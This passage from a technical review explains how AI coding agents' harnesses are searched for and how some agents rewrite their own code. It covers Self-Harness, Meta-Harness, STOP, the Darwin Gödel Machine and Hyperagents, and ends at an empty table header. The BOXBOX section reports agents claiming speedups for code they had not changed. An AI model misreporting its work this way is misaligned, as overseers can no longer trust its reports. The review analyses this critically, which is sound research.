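Let *P_in(h)* be the number of held-in attempts that pass with harness *h*, and *P_ho(h)* the number of held-out attempts that pass. The gate compares a candidate *h′* with the current harness *h*:

```
ΔP_in = P_in(h′) − P_in(h)
ΔP_ho = P_ho(h′) − P_ho(h)

accept h′ if   ΔP_in ≥ 0   and   ΔP_ho ≥ 0   and   max(ΔP_in, ΔP_ho) > 0
```

The gate accepts a candidate only if performance improves on at least one split and gets worse on neither. It also rejects candidates that change nothing or crash before producing a valid result.

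Suppose the current harness passes 37 of 86 held-in attempts and 17 of 42 held-out attempts, and the proposer writes three edits. The edits and their scores are invented.

| Candidate | Held-in passes | Held-out passes | ΔP_in | ΔP_ho | Result |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A: write the output file early | 40 | 17 | +3 | 0 | Accepted |
| B: explore for longer before editing | 43 | 15 | +6 | −2 | Rejected |
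| C: never repeat a failed command unchanged | 37 | 18 | 0 | +1 | Accepted |

B has the highest total, with four more passes than the current harness, but it has two fewer passes on the held-out tasks. Its gains may be specific to the failures the proposer saw. Shah and Kathrotia report a similar case from an experiment with a stricter gate. One edit raised the agent's turn limit from 12 to 18. The agent then solved more of the development tasks, but it solved fewer of the separate validation tasks and exceeded the token budget, so the gate rejected the edit.

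C passes because of one additional success in 128 attempts, which could easily be luck. The gate will accept many edits that do nothing, since the score on each split is then as likely to rise as to fall. If ties never occurred, both scores would rise a quarter of the time, and the edit would pass. If each split tied a third of the time, the edit would pass a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues run every task twice and add up the results to reduce the influence of a single lucky run. Repetition helps the gate catch harmful edits but does little against useless ones, because the gate doesn't require a minimum improvement.

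The loop now merges A and C. The gate has tested each separately, but the published algorithm doesn't run the merged harness until the start of the next round, when it serves as the new baseline. If the two edits interfere, the next round begins from a lower score, and its candidates only have to beat that score.

Much of the work is testing. In this example, one round takes 512 attempts, 128 each for the current harness and the three candidates.

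### Results on three benchmarks

The first version of *Self-Harness* (2026), published on 8 June, covered only Terminal-Bench-2.0. A later revision added SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld, in which an agent uses simulated apps, such as payment and music apps, and a program then checks the apps' state. Zhang and colleagues tested three open-weight models from different developers: MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5. Each model proposed the edits to its own harness.

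The experiments used 64 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, leaving out those that needed unreliable web resources or images. They also used 67 held-in and 33 held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For AppWorld, they used 90 held-in tasks from the official training set and 90 held-out tasks from the official test sets.

Zhang and colleagues report their results as percentages, which correspond to the counts below at two attempts per task. The Terminal-Bench figures fit a split of 43 held-in and 21 held-out tasks.

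| Benchmark | Model | Held-in passes | Held-out passes | Held-out pass rate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Terminal-Bench-2.0 (86 held-in and 42 held-out attempts) | MiniMax M2.5 | 37 → 43 | 17 → 26 | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 13 → 31 | 10 → 16 | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| | GLM-5 | 41 → 49 | 18 → 24 | 42.9% → 57.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (134 and 66) | MiniMax M2.5 | 69 → 78 | 23 → 27 | 34.8% → 40.9% |
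| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 27 → 57 | 12 → 26 | 18.2% → 39.4% |
| | GLM-5 | 72 → 78 | 32 → 33 | 48.5% → 50.0% |
| AppWorld (180 and 180) | MiniMax M2.5 | 93 → 113 | 82 → 99 | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 45 → 108 | 36 → 80 | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| | GLM-5 | 86 → 166 | 74 → 140 | 41.1% → 77.8% |

All nine pairs of model and benchmark improved on both splits. The largest gain was GLM-5's on AppWorld, where its overall pass rate rose from 44.4% (160 of 360 attempts) to 85.0% (306 of 360).

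### How far the scores can be trusted

The nine gains vary greatly in how strongly they show that a harness improved. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5 passed one more held-out attempt out of 66, a difference too small to show whether its harness improved. On AppWorld, it passed 66 more held-out attempts out of 180, far more than chance would produce.

MiniMax M2.5's result on Terminal-Bench is harder to judge, because some of its held-out gain is probably luck. The model tried each of the 21 held-out tasks twice with each harness, and its pass rate rose by 21 points, or nine passes. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points, about half the gain. That estimate is rough because two attempts at the same task are not independent. It is also odd that the model gained only six passes in 86 held-in attempts, since the proposer had designed its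 edits around held-in failures.

The blog review's objection also applies here. The gate selects edits by their scores on these 21 held-out tasks, so the tasks are not an untouched test set. Rerunning the final harness on them would remove the luck of individual attempts but not the effect of that selection. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping a third set of tasks that nobody uses until the search is over.

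*BOXBOX* (2026) reports a case in which an evolved harness did worse than the original on such a third set. It used a different method to evolve a harness for agents that make programs run faster. The diagnosis, which looked sound, was that agents had been reporting speedups for code that they had not changed, or had changed and then restored. The revised harness therefore required at least three timings of the old and new versions, along with evidence that the new code was correct. The experimenters compared three stages of the evolving harness on validation tasks and chose the last. On the test tasks, agents made programs 1.281 times as fast with that harness and 1.442 times as fast with the original.

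Xu gave each model 60 training tasks from each of five benchmarks for the harness search and ran the held-out tasks only after the harness was final. The average held-out score rose by 5.26 points for GLM-5.3 and by 4.95 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Xu estimated confidence intervals from thousands of random samples of the tasks, and both intervals excluded zero. Three independent searches with GPT-5.6 Sol ended at 60.71, 60.99 and 60.23, so the gain did not depend on one lucky search. However, GLM-5.3-Flash gained only 1.93 points, with an interval that included zero, and GPT-5.6 Luna finished below its starting point.

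These gains are much smaller than most of those in Self-Harness, but the cleaner test is only one possible reason. Xu used newer models and different benchmarks, and he used one harness for five kinds of task. His system also accepted any new harness that ran, regardless of its score. His results do show that a model can improve its own harness's performance on tasks that were not used in the search.

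Both methods began with very simple harnesses, which left obvious gaps to fill. Xu's evolved harnesses for GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as Claude Code and Codex. In their main results, Zhang and colleagues compare their final harnesses with the starting harness, not with a mature product or plain retries.

Part of GLM-5's large gain on AppWorld also comes from learning how the benchmark works. Its final harness contains a rule to read every page of a list before changing anything, which would be useful in many applications. Under a second rule, the agent includes an answer in the command that ends a task only if the task asks for information. In one failed run with the seed harness, GLM-5 read only the first page of transactions and returned an unnecessary answer. With the new rules, it read all the pages, updated all 12 records and left the answer empty. The paper does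 not separate the effects of the two rules, so it is unclear how much of the rise to 85.0% would carry over to software with different conventions.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accepted edits may reflect patterns specific to a benchmark, and that the method depends on good verifiers and complete traces. If a test suite misses a kind of error, the gate will accept an edit that makes the error more common, as long as the agent passes more tests. Zhang and colleagues call for stronger gates than a comparison of pass rates for changes with higher stakes.

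## Searching over whole harness programs

The Self-Harness proposer edits one configuration file and always starts from the current harness. Other systems let a proposer write the entire harness and keep many versions to compare. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, treat this as an optimisation problem over programs:

```
H* = the program H that maximises   E[ r(τ, x) ]
```

This is Shah and Kathrotia's problem without the token limit or the acceptance gate. *H* is the harness, and *r* is the score for the trace *τ* of an attempt at task *x*.

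Training a neural network involves calculating how a small change to each parameter would change the error, but no such calculation exists for replacing one line of code with another. A search over programs instead has to write a complete program, run it on a sample of tasks called the search set, and use the results to decide what to write next. Each evaluation takes many runs, so most searches can test only a few dozen programs. A bad score can also be hard to explain, because a decision about what to keep in memory may not cause an error until many steps later.

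### Two earlier searches

In 2024, two groups searched over agents written as code. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) gave a model a framework of fewer than 100 lines, with functions for calling a model and formatting prompts. The model, called the meta agent, reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, then writes a new agent as one function that receives a task and returns an answer. It reviews its design twice for novelty and gets up to five chances to repair the program if it crashes. The new agent joins the archive regardless of its score.

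Hu and colleagues ran 25 iterations of this search on small puzzles from ARC, in which the solver must infer a rule from pairs of grids. GPT-4 wrote the agents, which used GPT-3.5 to solve the puzzles. The best agent refined its answers with an elaborate feedback procedure. Its three main ideas had appeared in iterations 5, 11 and 12, and none had led to a high score at first.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AFlow* that a growing list of past agents is an inefficient guide for the search. AFlow instead arranges its programs in a tree, in which each child is a modified copy of its parent. It picks the next parent at random from the best programs and the original template, with a fifth of the probability spread evenly and the rest weighted towards higher scores. It then gives the proposer the results of earlier modifications to that parent. AFlow also narrows the search by fixing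 the model and supplying ready-made steps, such as "review and revise".

Both searches produce short workflows that arrange a few model calls to answer a question. These workflows lack most of what a long-running agent needs, such as context compaction and error handling for tools. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes the search by Hu and colleagues as a loop that selects material from the archive, generates an agent, evaluates it and stores the result. In both 2024 systems, the search algorithm determines what the proposer sees of earlier attempts, whereas in Meta-Harness the proposer chooses.

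### How Meta-Harness works

The proposer in Meta-Harness is Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the frozen model varies with the experiment. A search runs as follows:

1. The experimenters supply a few working harnesses. An evaluation program runs each one on the search set and saves its code, scores and traces in a separate folder.
2. The proposer looks through these folders with ordinary command-line tools, such as `grep`, which finds text in files. No rule tells it which harness to build on.
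3. It works out why earlier harnesses failed and writes one or more new ones, each a single Python file. It may change a few lines or start afresh.
4. A short test loads each new file and tries it on a few examples, which catches most broken programs within seconds.
5. The evaluation program runs the remaining harnesses on the search set and saves a folder for each. The proposer then returns to step 2.
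6. After a fixed number of iterations, the experimenters run the best harnesses on the test tasks.

A typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations. People still choose the search set and write instructions for the proposer on where to put its files and which files it must not change. Lee and colleagues found that improving these instructions helped more than changing the number of iterations.

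The proposer cannot read everything, because a single evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of records. In the most demanding setting, Terminal-Bench-2.0, it read a median of 82 files per iteration. About 41% of those files were harness code and 40% were traces.

The log of that run shows how the proposer used these files. The search began with Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built harness that scored 64.4%. The first two candidates each repaired a suspected fault in the loop and used a new prompt that told the agent to clean up. They scored 58.9% and 57.8%. In the third iteration, the proposer noticed that the two candidates shared the prompt and concluded that it had led agents to delete things they still needed. It restored the old prompt and kept the first candidate's repairs, and the resulting harness scored 63.3%. Three further changes to the loop and the prompt also scored below the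 original harness. In the seventh iteration, the proposer left the existing code alone and added a description of the computer to the agent's first input. This harness was the best of the run.

The proposer's reasoning was sensible, but its evidence was weak. The four scores are consistent with 58, 53, 52 and 57 passes out of 90 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the standard error of a difference between two harnesses would be about 7 percentage points, so the drops that prompted the diagnosis could have been due to chance.

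### Accuracy against input length

A harness that gives the model more text may score higher, but each call then costs more. Meta-Harness can keep the two measures apart. One harness dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The Pareto frontier is the set of harnesses that no other harness dominates. Here is an invented example:

| Candidate | Accuracy | Extra input tokens |
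| :- | :- | :- |
| A | 41% | 2,000 |
| B | 47% | 9,000 |
| C | 44% | 12,000 |

B dominates C because it is more accurate and uses less input. A and B both stay on the frontier, since A uses less input and B is more accurate. If the search combined the two measures into one score, someone would have to choose beforehand how many points of accuracy to subtract per 1,000 tokens. C would score below B whatever the penalty, but the ranking of A and B would depend on it. With a penalty of one point, A would score 39 and B 38. With half a point, A would score 40 and B 42.5.

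In a text classification experiment, the search ended with eight harnesses on the frontier. On the test data, the harness that added the least input (5,400 characters) scored 40.1%, and the most accurate scored 48.6% with 45,500 characters. The second shortest scored 40.2% with 22,300 characters. It stays on the frontier because dominance does not depend on the size of a difference, although few users would accept four times as much added input for a gain of 0.1 percentage points. A harness with a lucky score can stay there for the same reason.

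### Results in three fields

In the classification experiment, GPT-OSS-120B received labelled examples one at a time and then labelled new cases. It matched molecules with the substances used to make them, symptoms with diseases, and case descriptions with criminal charges. The best hand-designed alternative was ACE, which accumulates written notes from experience. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

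| Harness | Molecules | Symptoms | Charges | Average | Extra input tokens |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| All examples in the prompt | 15.0 | 78.3 | 29.0 | 40.8 | 12,300 |
| ACE | 16.0 | 77.8 | 29.0 | 40.9 | 50,800 |
| Meta-Harness | 14.0 | 86.8 | 45.0 | 48.6 | 11,400 |

The harness that the search found beat ACE by 7.7 points in accuracy with less than a quarter of the extra input. But putting all the examples in the prompt matched ACE's accuracy and used about as many tokens as the new harness. The accuracy gain is therefore more impressive than the token saving. Most of that gain came from the criminal charges task, and accuracy on the molecule task fell slightly.

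For olympiad mathematics, Lee and colleagues searched for a way to retrieve useful solved problems from a collection of more than 500,000. The search produced 109 candidates in 40 iterations, and they tested one on 200 new problems with five models. Average accuracy rose by 4.7 points, from 34.1% without retrieval to 38.8%. Standard keyword search raised it by 3.4 points. GPT-OSS-20B, the one of the five models used to select the harness during the search, gained only 3.0 points, so including it did not inflate the average.

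On Terminal-Bench-2.0, the new harness scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. It ranked second among Opus 4.6 agents on the leaderboard at the time, behind ForgeCode at 81.8%, though Lee and colleagues could not reproduce ForgeCode's score from its public code. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the new harness ranked first with 37.6%, ahead of Goose at 35.5%. The search used the same 89 tasks as the final evaluation, so these ranks do not show how the harness would do on new tasks.

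An outside test was less favourable. In *HERO*, Lu, Ossowski and colleagues (2026) ran Meta-Harness on four benchmarks in which a model writes database queries or Python functions. Average accuracy fell from the starting prompt's 59.4% to 58.2% on BIRD-SQL and from 47.9% to 45.3% on BigCodeBench, but rose from 44.7% to 46.0% on DSCodeBench and from 74.0% to 77.0% on CypherBench. Results varied enough between the three runs that both losses may be due to chance, but Lu and colleagues' own prompt optimiser gained between 4.2 and 11.5 points with a similar number of attempts.

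One likely reason is that each of these tasks requires a single short program, which leaves a harness few later steps to influence. The budget may also have been too small. It allowed 3,600 to 5,400 attempts per benchmark, enough to test 14 to 21 candidates on 250 tasks each.

### Why raw traces help

Lee and colleagues repeated the classification search but gave the proposer less information. In one version it received only the code and scores of earlier harnesses, and in another it also received summaries written by a language model. The last column shows how many harnesses beat the model working without examples.

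| What the proposer could read | Median accuracy | Best accuracy | Harnesses above the no-example score |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 | 26 |
| Code, scores and summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 | 23 |
| Code, scores and raw traces | 50.0 | 56.7 | 39 |

The median harness from the search with raw traces scored higher than the best harness from either of the other searches. Summaries made almost no difference. Without traces, the proposer did not benefit from seeing its own history. When it wrote each harness independently from the starting point, the median score was 34.0 and the best was 44.2.

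A summary can leave out the cause of a failure because its writer doesn't yet know which details will matter. Suppose a classification harness can store 200 examples and deletes the oldest ones to make room. After it has deleted every example of theft, the model labels a theft as a robbery. A proposer that reads only a summary learns that the model confuses theft with robbery, and adds a prompt explaining the difference. A proposer that reads the trace can see that the model's input had no examples of theft, follow the missing examples back to the deletion rule, and change it.

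The proposer can find some causes of failure only by comparing several harnesses. A summary of one failed Terminal-Bench candidate could easily have left out the clean-up prompt, which became suspicious only after a second candidate with the same prompt failed. The amount of compression also matters. Earlier optimisers worked with 100 to 30,000 tokens of feedback per step, which is at most 0.3% of a 10-million-token record.

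The evidence for traces comes from one kind of task and one strong proposer. Each median describes the harnesses within one search, so the medians don't show how much the results would vary between repeated searches. Still, the 15-point gap between medians is large, and it appeared in the one of the three experiments with the shortest traces.

### What a search can recover

How a search stores its history also determines which mistakes it can undo. Suppose the search limits the agent that repairs date handling to 15 steps. The limit helps on easy tasks, so the gate accepts it. A later edit makes the agent run the tests before stopping. This edit would also be useful, but the gate rejects it because the agent now runs out of steps.

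A search that refines a single harness, like Self-Harness, can discard a bad proposal but has trouble here because it would have to remove the limit and add the test run at the same time. A proposer that makes small, separate edits is unlikely to try that. Shah and Kathrotia note that such searches require few resources and are easy to audit, but often stall when an early choice restricts later ones.

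A search with a branching archive can go back to the version without the limit and add the test run there. It can also keep ideas that look unpromising at first, as the ARC search did. But an archive of whole programs does not show which part of each program was useful, so the proposer has to work that out by reading them. In the mathematics experiment, the Meta-Harness proposer did this when it merged the geometry method from one line of harnesses with the combinatorics method from another.

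*HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) organises the archive as a library of fixes. Each entry is labelled by the part of the harness that changed and the kind of failure the change addresses. For example, a fix for a model that uses up its reasoning budget without producing an answer goes under "runtime" and "thinking-runaway". The library keeps the best harness for each pair of labels, so a good fix stays in the library even when another harness scores higher overall. The proposer can write a new fix or combine several from the library.

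A candidate has to pass three checks on a random subset of the training tasks before a full evaluation. The run must be free of technical faults such as a crashed test environment, the new code must actually execute at least once, and the improvement must be statistically significant. For the last check, the program calculates the average improvement per task, Δ, and its standard deviation, σ, over *n* tasks:

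```
z = Δ / (σ / √n)        pass if Δ > 0 and z ≥ 1.96
```

A candidate with an average improvement of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.25 passes when tested on 40 tasks (z = 2.5) but not on 10 (z = 1.3). This rule is much stricter than the Self-Harness gate, which can accept an edit because of one extra success. But the ARC ideas that helped only in combination might never have entered a library with a rule this strict.

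Luo and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to improve harnesses for a frozen Qwen3.6-27B. Test scores rose on all seven benchmarks, by 5.1 to 15.4 points. All the gains were statistically significant except the smallest, on SWE-bench, which was measured on only 26 test tasks. When the researchers removed the significance check on Terminal-Bench-2.0, the final test score stayed the same, but two useless harnesses entered the library and the search ran to its limit of 20 rounds instead of stopping after 10.

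The library's contribution is less clear. On most benchmarks, the final harness combined fixes from more than one entry, but Luo and colleagues did not test the same search without the library. They compared HarnessBank with GEPA, which changes only prompts, and with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code. HarnessBank had significant gains on four of five benchmarks, the Darwin Gödel Machine on one and GEPA on none. However, the other two systems used Qwen as their proposer, while the paper lists the much stronger Opus 4.8 as HarnessBank's, so the proposer may explain part of the difference.

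The comparison does show that, without a strict check, the chosen version's score can fall when it is evaluated again. On a set of programming problems, the Darwin Gödel Machine chose the best of 15 versions after a single attempt at each of 15 tasks. That version had solved 11 tasks (73.3%), but it solved 8 (53.3%) in a second evaluation.

### The cost of a search

Searches have needed more resources as the programs have grown. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports spending about $44 on one AFlow search of 20 rounds. HarnessBank and two competing methods each used between 780 and 2,310 attempts per benchmark. The Meta-Harness mathematics search needed far more. Its paper gives the size of the search set as 250 problems in one place and 88 in another, so trying each of the 109 candidates once per problem would take about 27,000 or 9,600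 attempts.

The proposer's reading and writing add to these counts, and a limit on attempts does not limit how much it reads and writes. Lee and colleagues report that a Meta-Harness search finishes in a few hours, but it took about 24 hours in Lu and colleagues' test on BigCodeBench.

Whether a search is worth running depends on how often people use the harness and how many tokens each use takes. Shah and Kathrotia compared two searches for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 40 held-out software bugs. The starting harness solved 2 of them.

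| Harness | Search runs | Bugs solved | Tokens per task |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Starting harness | 0 | 2 of 40 | 114,800 |
| All parts rewritten at once, no gate | 24 | 17 of 40 | 451,600 |
| One part changed at a time, with a gate | 100 | 16 of 40 | 46,700 |

The search with a gate needed four times as many runs as the complete rewrite, but its harness uses 68,100 fewer tokens per task than the starting harness, which makes up for the tokens spent on the search in under 100 tasks. The complete rewrite solved one more bug, which could easily be chance, and its harness uses almost ten times as many tokens per task as the gated one. Although its search used fewer tokens, its total token use is higher after a few dozen tasks at most.

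## Improvers that rewrite themselves

Meta-Harness improves its harnesses, but Claude Code, which writes them, stays the same from the first iteration to the last. Other systems let the program that makes the edits also edit itself. Suppose a coding agent can change a file only by rewriting all of it, and sometimes drops lines from long files. If it gives itself a tool that replaces a single passage, it will more reliably fix other programs, such as one that mishandles dates, and it will also more reliably make the next change to its own code. If the improvement in editing its own code is large enough, each round of changes makes the next more productive.

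### The Self-Taught Optimizer

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this loop, built around a program called an improver. The improver takes some code, a utility function that scores the code, and a language model, and returns a new version of the code that should score higher. The first version, called the seed improver, asks the model for several rewrites and returns the one with the highest score.

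An improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself. It then needs a utility function that scores improvers. STOP uses a meta-utility, û, which runs an improver on a set *D* of ordinary tasks and averages the scores of the programs it returns:

```
û(I) = (1/|D|) · Σ u( I(u, s, L) )     summed over the tasks (u, s) in D
I_t  = I_{t−1}( û, I_{t−1}, L )        round t
```

In the second line, the current improver receives its own code as the thing to improve and the meta-utility as the way to score it. Two rounds might go as follows, with invented scores:

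```
round 1: I0 works on the code of I0
    the model writes A, B and C
    û(A) = 0.62    û(B) = 0.67    û(C) = 0 (crashes)
    I0 returns B, which revises its two best candidates once more
    I1 = B
round 2: I1 works on the code of I1
    the model writes D and E:       û(D)  = 0.66    û(E)  = 0.69
    the model revises both:         û(D2) = 0.71    û(E2) = 0.68
    I1 returns D2
    I2 = D2
```

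The seed improver would have returned E in round 2, but I1 finds D2 because it uses the method it acquired in round 1. This method takes many model calls. If an improver calls the model ten times per task and *D* contains five tasks, scoring a single candidate takes 50 calls.

Zelikman and colleagues tested STOP on a puzzle in which a program must work out a hidden rule from strings of ten bits, some of them wrongly labelled. When the model rewrites the improver, its prompt contains only placeholders for the task, so it cannot write tricks for this puzzle into the code. With GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose over the first three rounds. The team then applied an improver from the fourth round of one run, without further changes, to five other tasks. The table gives the percentage score of the program each improver returned.

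| Task | Starting program | Seed improver | Improved improver |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Satisfying a logical formula (3-SAT) | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Splitting a network in two (Maxcut) | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| The bit puzzle without wrong labels | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 |
| Distances between strings | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Assigning facilities to sites | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 |

GPT-4 most often proposed beam search, which keeps the best few versions and develops each of them further. It also proposed genetic algorithms, which mutate and combine earlier versions, and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse version, but less often as the search goes on. Some of the genetic algorithms changed characters at random, which almost never produces working code. The training data for this version of GPT-4 ended in 2021, and several of the model's workable ideas resembled harnesses that researchers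 published later.

Average scores fell when the weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, rewrote their improvers, and only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. One of its strategies gave each line of code a low probability of having its text replaced, which did little damage to a short puzzle solution but broke the much longer improver. STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad version also runs the next round.

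### Agents that edit their own code

The idea of a self-rewriting program is much older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber first described his Gödel machine in 2003. As *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) explains, its software includes axioms about its own code and hardware, a formal goal, and a program that searches for proofs. The machine rewrites itself only once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its utility, and it does so even if the rewrite destroys the proof searcher.

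Nobody can write such a proof for a language-model agent. A tool that runs tests might help one model but make another perform worse, depending on their training. Practical systems therefore make the change and measure the result.

In *Gödel Agent* (2024), Yin, Wang and colleagues built an agent that rewrites its own code. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the agent relies on monkey patching, which replaces functions in a program while it is running. Yin and colleagues tested it on reading comprehension, mathematics and knowledge questions, so a higher score did not necessarily mean that the agent had become better at editing code. They also warn that an agent may make itself so complex that it can no longer understand its own code well enough to improve it.

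Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, used a full coding agent, for which an evaluation task and a change to itself are the same kind of work. The agent with the best record so far reads the archive of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and writes the next version. The record includes cost and time:

```
U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 · (1 − time/300 s)
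```

Cost and time count only up to $10 and 300 seconds per problem, and a run that exceeds the time limit loses half its utility. An agent that solves 40% of problems at $2 and 150 seconds each has a utility of 0.525, while one that solves 50% at $6 and 240 seconds each has a utility of 0.40. The loop can therefore select an agent that solves fewer problems.

The score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. Most of the work ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent began by overwriting whole files but soon wrote itself tools for smaller edits. Later it added a tool that finds where a Python program defines a name. Progress was uneven, and the score fell from 44% to 27% one round before the peak. With 50 tasks, chance can easily shift a score by 7 points, so the exact height of the peak means little, but the overall rise is too large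 to be due to chance.

The agent hardly improved in a second experiment, which used competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The reasoning model o3-mini scores 87% and 79% on these two sets by itself, while the starting agent, which could consult o3-mini, averaged 76%. In many runs the main agent just passed the question to o3-mini, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning aids the agent later built interrupted o3-mini's reasoning.

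### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A loop that always builds on the best agent can stall in the same way as Self-Harness. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore combined self-editing with an archive like the one in the 2024 ARC search, which Hu had led. The loop works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
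2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes one new feature.
3. It receives this proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it does well, a larger set.
5. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

An agent that solves 30% of tasks and has no children may therefore rank ahead of one that solves 40% and has four. This keeps weaker branches in the search. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

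The first agent had only a shell and a tool that viewed or replaced whole files. After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent could view selected lines and replace single passages. It also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose among them. The experimenters repeated the search with parts of the method removed. The scores are percentages.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
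| :- | :- | :- |
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full method | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The latest agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages. The scores in the table come from parts of each benchmark. On all of Polyglot, the best agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%. On SWE-bench, 19 of the 30 points gained remained when the starting agent made every edit, so self-editing accounts for at most about a third of the gain. Building only on the latest version removed almost all of the gain. Three runs of the full method on the Polyglot subset averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 10-point lead over a fixed editor is unlikely to be due to luck alone. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the paper describes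 its API costs as significant.

### Better parents and better evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that solves more programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that the two often diverge. They judge a parent by its clade, the agent together with all its descendants. For each agent, the search draws a random number:

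```
draw(a) ~ Beta( κ(1 + passes), κ(1 + failures) )     counted over the clade of a
```

It then edits the agent with the highest draw. The draws cluster around the clade's pass rate, more tightly as results accumulate, and κ controls how widely they spread. Suppose agent A passed 14 of its own 20 attempts and its clade passed 40 of 100, while agent B passed 10 of 20 and its clade passed 60 of 100. With κ = 1, the search will nearly always choose B, even though A had the higher pass rate on its own attempts.

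The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps this rule but changes what the chosen agent reads before it edits itself. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that each edit in both earlier systems starts from one failed run. Their system adds two alternatives. The agent may compare its own runs on two different tasks to look for a common fault, or compare its run with a run by an agent from another lineage on the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the first tries to work out what that agent did differently and writes its own version without copying any code.

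Liu and colleagues gave the Huxley and Mendel methods 200 attempts and 24 self-edits each, or only about eight attempts per version, all with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley method improved from 68.3% to 73.3% and the Mendel method to 78.3%, a difference of three tasks. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the Huxley method improved from 50.8% to 77.9% and the Mendel method to 93.2%. The Mendel method's Polyglot score fell to 79.7% without comparisons across tasks and to 74.6% without comparisons across lineages.

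The Polyglot lead is large, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could run only a few repeated searches. Their mathematical argument adds little support, because it shows only that comparisons speed up the search if they help the agent find the real fault. In their simulation, the advantage disappears when the comparisons don't help with this.

The result is also weaker evidence of recursive self-improvement than the machine's name suggests. The extra gain came from people redesigning a part of the search that the agents cannot edit. The benchmark scores measure how well the final agent writes code, and if Wang and colleagues are right, that is a poor guide to how well it would improve itself.

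### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, human-written procedure turns test logs into the agent's next instruction for editing itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the tasks and a meta agent that rewrites both parts. The tasks therefore don't have to involve programming. Getting better at writing poetry doesn't automatically make an agent better at changing its own code, but a hyperagent can work on the two skills separately.

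The experimenters tried hyperagents on two jobs in the same run, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. In the robot job, the agents practised writing reward functions for walking forward, then were tested on writing one that made the robot raise its torso as high as possible. The table gives median test scores from five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

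| Version | Paper review | Robot reward |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

Hyperagents did at least as well as the version people adapted by hand, and the differences between the two could be due to chance. They did no better than the older Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, where that system's fixed procedure suits the task.

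The starting agent gave its answers in a format the scoring program could not read, so the zeros in the paper review column do not mean that the model cannot judge papers. Part of the gain came from correcting the format, which a fixed meta agent usually failed to do in 100 rounds.

### Measuring the ability to improve

A benchmark score can rise through ordinary search, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's run with a fixed editor shows. To test whether the editor has improved, experimenters must give the old and new editors the same starting program and budget, then compare the results. STOP's five transfer tasks are a small test of this kind. They show that GPT-4's improved code was better at improving puzzle programs, but they don't show that it was better at improving itself.

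*Hyperagents* contains the most direct test with full agents. A meta agent, which stays fixed throughout, makes *k* attempts to improve a given task agent. The measure, improvement@k, is the gain in test score from the original task agent to the best one produced. Zhang and colleagues took agents from the paper review and robotics runs and tested them on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, with 50 attempts.

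| Carried over from earlier runs | Median gain | 95% interval |
| :- | :- | :- |
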